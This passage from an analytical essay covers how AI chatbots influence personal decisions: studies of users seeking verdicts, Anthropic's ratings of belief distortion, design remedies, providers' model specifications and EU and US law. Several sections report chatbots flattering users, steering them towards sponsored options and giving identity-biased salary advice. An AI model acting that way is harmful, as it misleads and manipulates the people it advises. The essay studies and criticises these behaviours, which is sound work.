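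After seeing the results, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. Nineteen planned to ask for fewer verdicts. One donor wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Seven wanted to use AI more. The researchers avoided mentioning any harms, but the software's headings may have influenced these answers, because few people like to see their messages sorted under "Tell me what to think or do" rather than "Help me work it out myself". By the standard of reflective endorsement, about half of these donors had no complaint about how much they used AI. Nobody has followed the other half to see whether they changed.

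### Looking for harm in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic searched more directly for signs of harm. They had a version of Claude rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It assessed whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user handed over moral judgements, and whether the user handed over actions that ought to express their values. The ratings ran from none to severe.

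These ratings measure potential harm. The researchers compare a conversation with such potential to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That power is dangerous only if the doctor misuses it. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the researchers therefore also used the model to look for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

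| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs were distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | None detected |

Roughly 720 of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs of distorted beliefs, and about 270 showed signs of actions that people later disowned. In some of the latter conversations, users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Because so many conversations are about programming, the overall rates understate the risk for people who want personal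 advice.

The researchers consider the rates of actual harm a lower bound. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. This is a strong reason to expect undercounting, especially for value judgements, since a person whose values had shifted might see nothing to report. There may be some overcounting too, because people also regret decisions that were entirely their own, and a remark made in embarrassment does not prove that the message misrepresented them. The ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

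Potential for harm was more common among users who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot or unable to manage without it. This doesn't show that dependence weakens judgement. Distressed people may both depend more on a chatbot and have more trouble judging its answers, and the same model rated both the potential for harm and the user's state from the same transcript.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. If people reward a chatbot for deciding for them, preference training could make it do so more often. Sharma and colleagues allow for the less worrying explanation that many people really do want to defer.

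### Whether the ability to decide declines

One argument is that people will lose the ability to judge for themselves, because judgement improves with practice and a person who always gets an immediate answer doesn't practise. Cheng and colleagues stress the practice of staying with an uncertain question for a while, since it often takes new experiences to make clear whether to leave a partner or change career. A quick answer relieves the discomfort of not knowing and may lead people to stop thinking too early.

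Advice from a chatbot may also strengthen people's judgement. A clerk deciding whether to leave her job who has seen a chatbot ask about savings, notice periods and other offers may remember to consider them next time, much as people learn from watching a good adviser. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the chatbot responds, since she learns very little from one that just replies "quit".

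None of the studies described here took the chatbot away after long use and tested how people decided without it. The nearest measure comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who asked people how capable they felt in general on the first and last days of a five-day study. A personalised chatbot affected this no differently from an ordinary one. But five days is short, no group went without a chatbot, and feeling capable is different from deciding well. People whose judgement had declined might even feel more capable if they mistook the chatbot's help for their own ability.

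A growing number of oracle requests cannot settle the question either. People may ask for more verdicts because their judgement has weakened, because the models have improved, or because their lives have become harder. One of Cheng and colleagues' donors attributed the requests to self-doubt, which suggests that lack of confidence can be a cause of oracle use as well as a result. Another asked for decisions when under stress and preferred to work things out alone once life had calmed down, which sounds more like temporary reliance than a lasting loss of judgement.

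A convincing test would randomly assign people to spend several months with a chatbot that gives verdicts, with one that helps them reason, or without one. Everyone would then make new decisions without a chatbot. Researchers could not mark answers to questions about values right or wrong, but they could check whether people noticed the important facts, considered the other person's side, and were still satisfied with their choice months later.

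### Whether people stop asking each other

Akbulut and colleagues' trial has the most detailed evidence on human advisers. Before and after the five days of conversations about relationships, participants rated how comfortable they were asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice. By the end, people with the ordinary chatbot were less comfortable asking a friend (by 0.62 points), an expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26) than asking a chatbot. Participants had also become less comfortable asking human advisers since the start, except in the group whose chatbot had a profile from a questionnaire.

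The trial doesn't show that the chatbots caused the fall in participants' willingness to consult their friends, because every group used one. All the participants had spent five days on subjects such as strained relationships and people who drained their energy. Writing a diary or reading a self-help book on the same subjects might have had the same effect.

The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random. By the end, people in the questionnaire group were clearly more comfortable asking experts than people with the ordinary chatbot were. The difference in comfort with asking friends was too small to be certain. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a file on its user feels like a machine, while one that remembers past conversations feels more like a person and can more easily replace one, but they did not test this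 explanation.

Repeated use mattered more than personalisation for how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they found it. People were initially less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the one without personalisation. Willingness then rose from day to day in all three groups, and the questionnaire group partly caught up. Luettgau and colleagues, by contrast, found that personal details made people slightly more likely to follow advice, but they asked people weeks later what they had done, not how willing they were to take the advice. Their model also had details of the specific problem, which may have made its suggestions more practical.

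Over the five days, people also became somewhat more accepting of others who ask chatbots for advice, and considerably more accepting of those who look to chatbots for friendship or tell them intimate things. Both personalised groups ended up less accepting of asking for advice than the ordinary group, so personalisation again did not have the effect its critics would predict.

People may feel more at ease with a chatbot without changing how they behave towards others. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, which included a group without AI, people who talked to a flattering chatbot showed a weaker preference for confiding in friends and family, but spent no less time with others. Measuring time together would not show whether they confided less, because someone can spend an evening with a friend without mentioning what is on their mind.

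How much is lost also depends on who the human advisers are. A person whose family mocks his worries may do better with a chatbot, and may become more willing to talk to others once he has put those worries into words. But the clerk's colleague knows the manager, will notice in July if the clerk is miserable, and may one day want advice in return. To find out whether chatbots displace advisers like this colleague, researchers would need to track over months whom people actually consulted about a decision, and compare chatbot users with similar people who had no chatbot to ask.

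## Which principles, design remedies and laws for recommender systems still work for advice

Nobody has yet run the long trials that could show whether chatbots weaken people's judgement, but providers and legislators have to decide now what chatbots may do. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of limits on personalised models. The law would set restrictions that nobody could switch off, providers could add their own, and users would adjust the rest. Recommender systems already have rules of all three kinds, but most were designed for ranked lists, and some are hard to apply to a paragraph of text.

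### Transparency

A video platform can tell a user that her recommendations depend mainly on her viewing history and on how long similar users watched. This explanation is accurate because the software used those data to rank the videos. A chatbot's explanation looks better but is less reliable, because the model generates it the same way it generates the advice. Suppose a model suggests a lower salary to Emily than to Michael, as several models did when researchers changed only the candidate's identity. It will probably justify the figure by citing market rates, as people usually do, and Emily will see no sign that her name made a difference.

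A provider can truthfully disclose the standing instructions, stored memories, web passages and any commercial arrangement that went into the prompt. The clerk might then see that the prompt included a note from March about her manager, which could have influenced the answer. To find out whether it did, the provider would have to compare many answers generated with and without the note, much as Qiu and Mei's measure does for commercial instructions. Few providers would do this for every question, but providers could test common kinds of note and publish the results.

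OpenAI's latest guidance makes such disclosure less likely within the answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to use what they remember about a user without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. This makes the prose smoother and may stop a chatbot from mentioning the clerk's burnout while a colleague is looking at her screen. But she can't correct an out-of-date note if she doesn't know the model used it. A list of sources and memories that she could open beneath the answer would let her check what the model used while keeping private details out of the answer.

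### Control

Someone who switches off a personalised feed usually gets posts in chronological order, a rule anyone can understand. Chatbots have no equivalent. If a user turns off memory, the model still has the tendencies it acquired in preference training and can still make inferences from the user's name and wording.

In other ways she has more control than a recommender system gives her. She can delete the note from March, or write a standing instruction such as "ask me questions before you give an opinion". But people may not think to do this. Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 chat donors how they would like an AI to answer personal questions. Of these, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, 24 wanted an equal balance of help and direction, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. Yet one donor wrote that asking for help to work things out "never felt like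 an option". A visible choice between a quick opinion and a longer discussion would probably reach more people than a settings page.

### Diversity and the charge of paternalism

A recommender system adds variety by changing the list, and a chatbot can add it within one answer, for example by giving three ways to read the manager's email. But it is harder to tell whether the variety in a chatbot's answer is real. In the experiment with sponsored books, models steered people by describing the alternatives briefly and blandly, so an answer with five options may present only one as worth choosing.

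A model can also list options to avoid being candid. If the man who has been offered £110,000 for his pension has a poor offer, he needs to be told so, and a balanced list of pros and cons might hide this. Offering several options helps most when the choice depends on what the person values.

Critics may call it paternalistic to give people options when they asked for an answer. *Social Influence for Societal Interest* (Fabbri, 2023) discusses a similar objection to recommender systems, that a user may prefer items close to her tastes over items that designers consider better for society. Fabbri replies with Luciano Floridi's distinction between changing the information people have and changing the structure of their choice. A system can make a user answer a question about what she is looking for before it recommends anything, while leaving the range of items unchanged. Fabbri thinks this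 makes her more aware of her preferences without limiting her autonomy, and suggests that conversational systems are well suited to it.

A chatbot could similarly ask the clerk what would have to change for her to stay, then answer her original question. This is mild paternalism, if it is paternalism at all, though a compulsory question would annoy somebody who had already thought about the decision for a month. Fabbri also expects companies to like the approach, because the answers give them data about explicit preferences. That seems harmless for films, but data from advice would include people's debts and marriages, so the company's incentive to collect it is a reason for tighter limits on what it keeps.

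### Accountability

An auditor who has a ranking system's inputs can often rerun the system and get the same ranking. A chatbot's answers vary, so a transcript shows which answer the clerk got but not whether that answer was typical or a rare error.

Auditors therefore have to compare rates. If an auditor asks two versions of a question n times each, and about half the replies recommend resigning, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is roughly

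1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

To get this down to five percentage points, the auditor needs about 770 replies to each version. Software can easily collect that many, but only if the auditor can recreate the original conditions. For that, the provider would have to keep old models available and record which model, instructions, memories and web passages produced each reply.

Such records create the privacy problem that Lange found in the duty of care. As a compromise, the provider could keep the technical settings and the user could keep the conversation. If she complained, she could hand over her copy, and an auditor could put her question to the same model a few hundred times. This would not help people who never realise they have a complaint, so somebody would still have to test the model with invented cases.

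### Trials of answers that leave the decision to the user

Writers on advice have proposed that chatbots ask questions first, set out options, admit uncertainty, push back and refer people to a human adviser. Cheng and colleagues tested some of these ideas together. They counted an answer as oracular if it supplied the interpretation, decision or wording itself. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", recommending one is oracular even if the answer cites evidence, but giving facts about PhD programmes or asking questions that help the person reflect is not.

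Their first method was to add a sentence about the user's goal to the prompt. All seven models they tested gave fewer oracular answers when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. The researchers also let the models guess the goal. The three commercial models guessed "fast answer" for 47% to 58% of prompts, while the four small open models did so for at most 8%. A general instruction to consider users' long-term goals did not change the answers.

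The second method was further training on 6,821 pairs of replies, one oracular and one not. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here y₊ is the preferred reply, y₋ is the oracular one, and π and π₀ are again the model during and before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other, and β, which the researchers set at 0.1, controls how far the model has to move from its starting point. Training with this loss reduced oracular answers in the open models about as much as the added sentence did. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the preferred replies and judged the results, so the test may have partly measured how closely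 the other models had learned to imitate it.

However, a standard reward model gave its lowest scores to the models that had moved furthest from oracular answers, partly because a clarifying question is less immediately helpful. The researchers then showed 198 people pairs of replies. One group, asked which reply they preferred, chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. Another group, asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, chose it 53% of the time. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but 53% is not clearly more than half.

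A provider could easily accept a preference as small as 54 to 46, but preference training can exaggerate it, as in Gârbacea's case of the raters who prefer direct answers. With β again at 0.1, the share of oracular replies would rise from half to about 83%. A provider that wants its model to help people think would therefore have to ask raters a different question or overrule them.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment gives a reason to be careful with pushback. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a flattering chatbot and 5.5% of messages to one that challenged people, compared with 4.4% for a neutral one. Perhaps an argumentative chatbot leads people to ask who is right. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model should disagree when it has a reason to, and that contradicting people routinely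 does not solve the problem of flattery.

The case for admitting uncertainty rests on earlier research, cited by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models are reluctant to admit it and that people rely on them more as a result. How a model should admit uncertainty depends on the question. A chatbot that is unsure of the clerk's notice period can tell her which clause of her contract to check. If she asks whether she would be happier elsewhere, a figure such as "70% likely" would add false precision. Telling her to speak to the colleague who knows her manager would be more useful than a percentage or a general recommendation to seek professional help.

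### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Providers have begun to write such ideas into their own rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith and published in January 2026.

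| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, then leave the decision to the user | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, while voicing concerns |
| Flattery | Do not optimise for immediate approval | Do not flatter or give empty validation |
| Dependence | Support the user's own thinking instead of replacing it | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection; help people who lean on Claude emotionally to find other support too |

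OpenAI's change is larger than it looks. Its *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their freedom to customise the tool, so a clerk who wanted a one-word verdict should probably have got one. The new value gives the model a reason to ask about her savings first. In the example Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. This is a reasonable answer both to the charge of paternalism and to the opposite fear that a chatbot will go along with whatever mood the user is in.

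The two companies differ more in method than in aims. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow this chain even when some people would dislike the result, because OpenAI values human autonomy. Users can explicitly override many of the rules, so the clerk can still insist on a verdict. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement of whether a person would endorse her reliance on it. This standard is good but hard to apply, since many of Cheng's donors misjudged how they used chatbots until they saw the data.

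Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. More basically, publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's February 2025 version already told models not to be sycophantic, and two months later the company released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has since built to measure how well its models follow the document. Outsiders cannot enforce the rules unless a law gives them the power to do so.

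### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the best-known legal rules for recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.

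Article 27 covers only online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. Answering the clerk privately does not fit that description. The Act also defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritise information, so it is unclear how Article 38 applies to a search engine that is not a platform.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that this was the first such decision about an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. But people often use ChatGPT without searching, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation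 Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and whether the designation covers the chat function is still open. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine.

The additional duties start in January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health, minors and mental well-being. It will also have to pay for independent audits and keep a public archive of its advertisements. Vetted researchers will be able to request data, but other researchers get a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the interface, which is of limited use for studying private conversations.

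These risk assessment duties suit advice better than Articles 27 and 38 do, because an auditor can measure how often a model flatters users without asking for the "parameters" of a sentence. But the assessments concern effects on the public and don't entitle the clerk to a better answer. A ban on profiling would be awkward to apply to advice, because the clerk wants the chatbot to take her mortgage into account. A workable version might let it use only what she has typed in the current conversation.

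### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots whether or not they search the web. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

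The ban covers techniques that have the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble states that a provider need not intend the harm. This helps bring a model that has learned to manipulate by trial and error within the ban, though lawyers can still argue about what "purposefully" means when nobody planned the technique. The requirement of significant harm excludes many more cases. A chatbot that frightens the clerk into buying an £80 CV service may manipulate her by every philosophical definition and still be lawful under Article 5, because losing £80 is hardly significant harm.

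A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would protect someone in extreme poverty but probably not someone anxious after a bad month at work, although this is the kind of weakness a chatbot with memory is best placed to detect.

### Licensed advice and state laws

Laws on professional advice are much older, and they vary by profession. In England, anyone may give general advice on employment law, because the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. In the United States, each state restricts the practice of law. The Federal Trade Commission took action against the company DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer", alleging that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, in 2025,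 included a payment of $193,000 and concerned the company's claims about its product, so this approach is harder to use against a provider that makes no such claims.

Medical rules have a similar gap. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A company can therefore keep a chatbot that answers medical questions outside the regulation by presenting it as a general tool, at least if the chatbot's marketing and design fit that description.

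The pension example shows a more effective approach, a check at the point of the transaction that doesn't depend on anyone monitoring the conversation. Before a member gives up guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000, British law requires the pension scheme to check that he has taken advice from an authorised adviser. The Financial Conduct Authority tells these advisers to start by assuming that a transfer will be unsuitable. A chatbot may tell the man with the £110,000 offer to accept, but the scheme can't pay out on the basis of that answer. No comparable check exists when somebody resigns or ends a marriage, and few people would want one.

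Several US states have passed laws aimed at chatbots themselves:

- Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.
- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. They may not use what a person tells them to target advertisements, and must label any product they promote.
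- California forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. A separate law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people harmed by violations to sue.

Utah's rule on advertisements is close to the duty of loyalty that writers on fiduciaries propose, but it covers only chatbots that people would reasonably take for a form of therapy. The clerk might tell a general assistant the same things. The laws mostly regulate products according to their purpose, but people use the same product for many purposes.

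### Who pays for bad advice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, found the airline negligent, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

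This is a sensible answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for a chatbot's words, but the case was easy because the airline was speaking to its own customer about its own fares. A provider whose model misstates a stranger's employment contract can reply that it never took responsibility for knowing what the contract said. Disclaimers may also help a provider's defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's claim over invented accusations against him, partly because the journalist who read them had received warnings from ChatGPT that it could be wrong.

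In cases of physical harm, plaintiffs have argued instead that the chatbot is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so the court never had to decide whether a harmful conversation is a defect in the app or an expression of ideas.

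European law faces the same difficulty. A new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but its preamble excludes information as such. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. It held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider will presumably compare its chatbot to the newspaper. An injured user can answer that a newspaper prints a fixed text, whereas the chatbot's software generated the faulty sentence as it ran. The user's argument seems better, but no court is bound to accept it. In any case, the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not a lost salary.

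Recommender systems often have stronger legal protection than chatbots. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A platform that recommends a stranger's video about quitting a job can rely on this protection, but a chatbot's provider has a weaker claim to it because its model generated the answer.

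### One reply, sentence by sentence

Suppose the clerk lives in Dublin, where EU law applies, and asks ChatGPT whether to quit. The reply has four parts, with a labelled advertisement below it.

| What she reads | Rule that may apply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "You only need to give one week's notice" (false, from a web page) | Systemic risk duties for search, from January 2027; ordinary negligence law | The risk duties give her no compensation, and a negligence claim would have to get past the disclaimer |
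| "Your chest pains are probably stress" | Medical device rules, if the provider intends the model for diagnosis; product liability, if she is injured | General-purpose chatbots; advice that a court classes as mere information |
| "Put your savings into this fund while you look for work" | EU investment rules, if this counts as a personal recommendation by a business | General education about investing |
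| An advertisement for a CV service | Consumer law against hidden advertising; the public archive of advertisements, from January 2027 | The provider's interest in bringing her back |
| "Resign tomorrow. You'll regret it if you stay" | The ban on manipulation, if the technique and the harm are serious enough | Advice that is hasty, flattering or wrong for her |

She asked about the last of these, which the law hardly touches. One reason is that friends and columnists may also tell her to resign. Another is that a regulator that decided which answer was right would be imposing its own idea of a good career. The law could still regulate how the provider arrives at such answers, for instance by requiring it to test how often its model recommends an irreversible step before asking any questions, and to publish the result. For now, whether the chatbot asks about her savings depends on the provider's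 own rules and on how well the model follows them.
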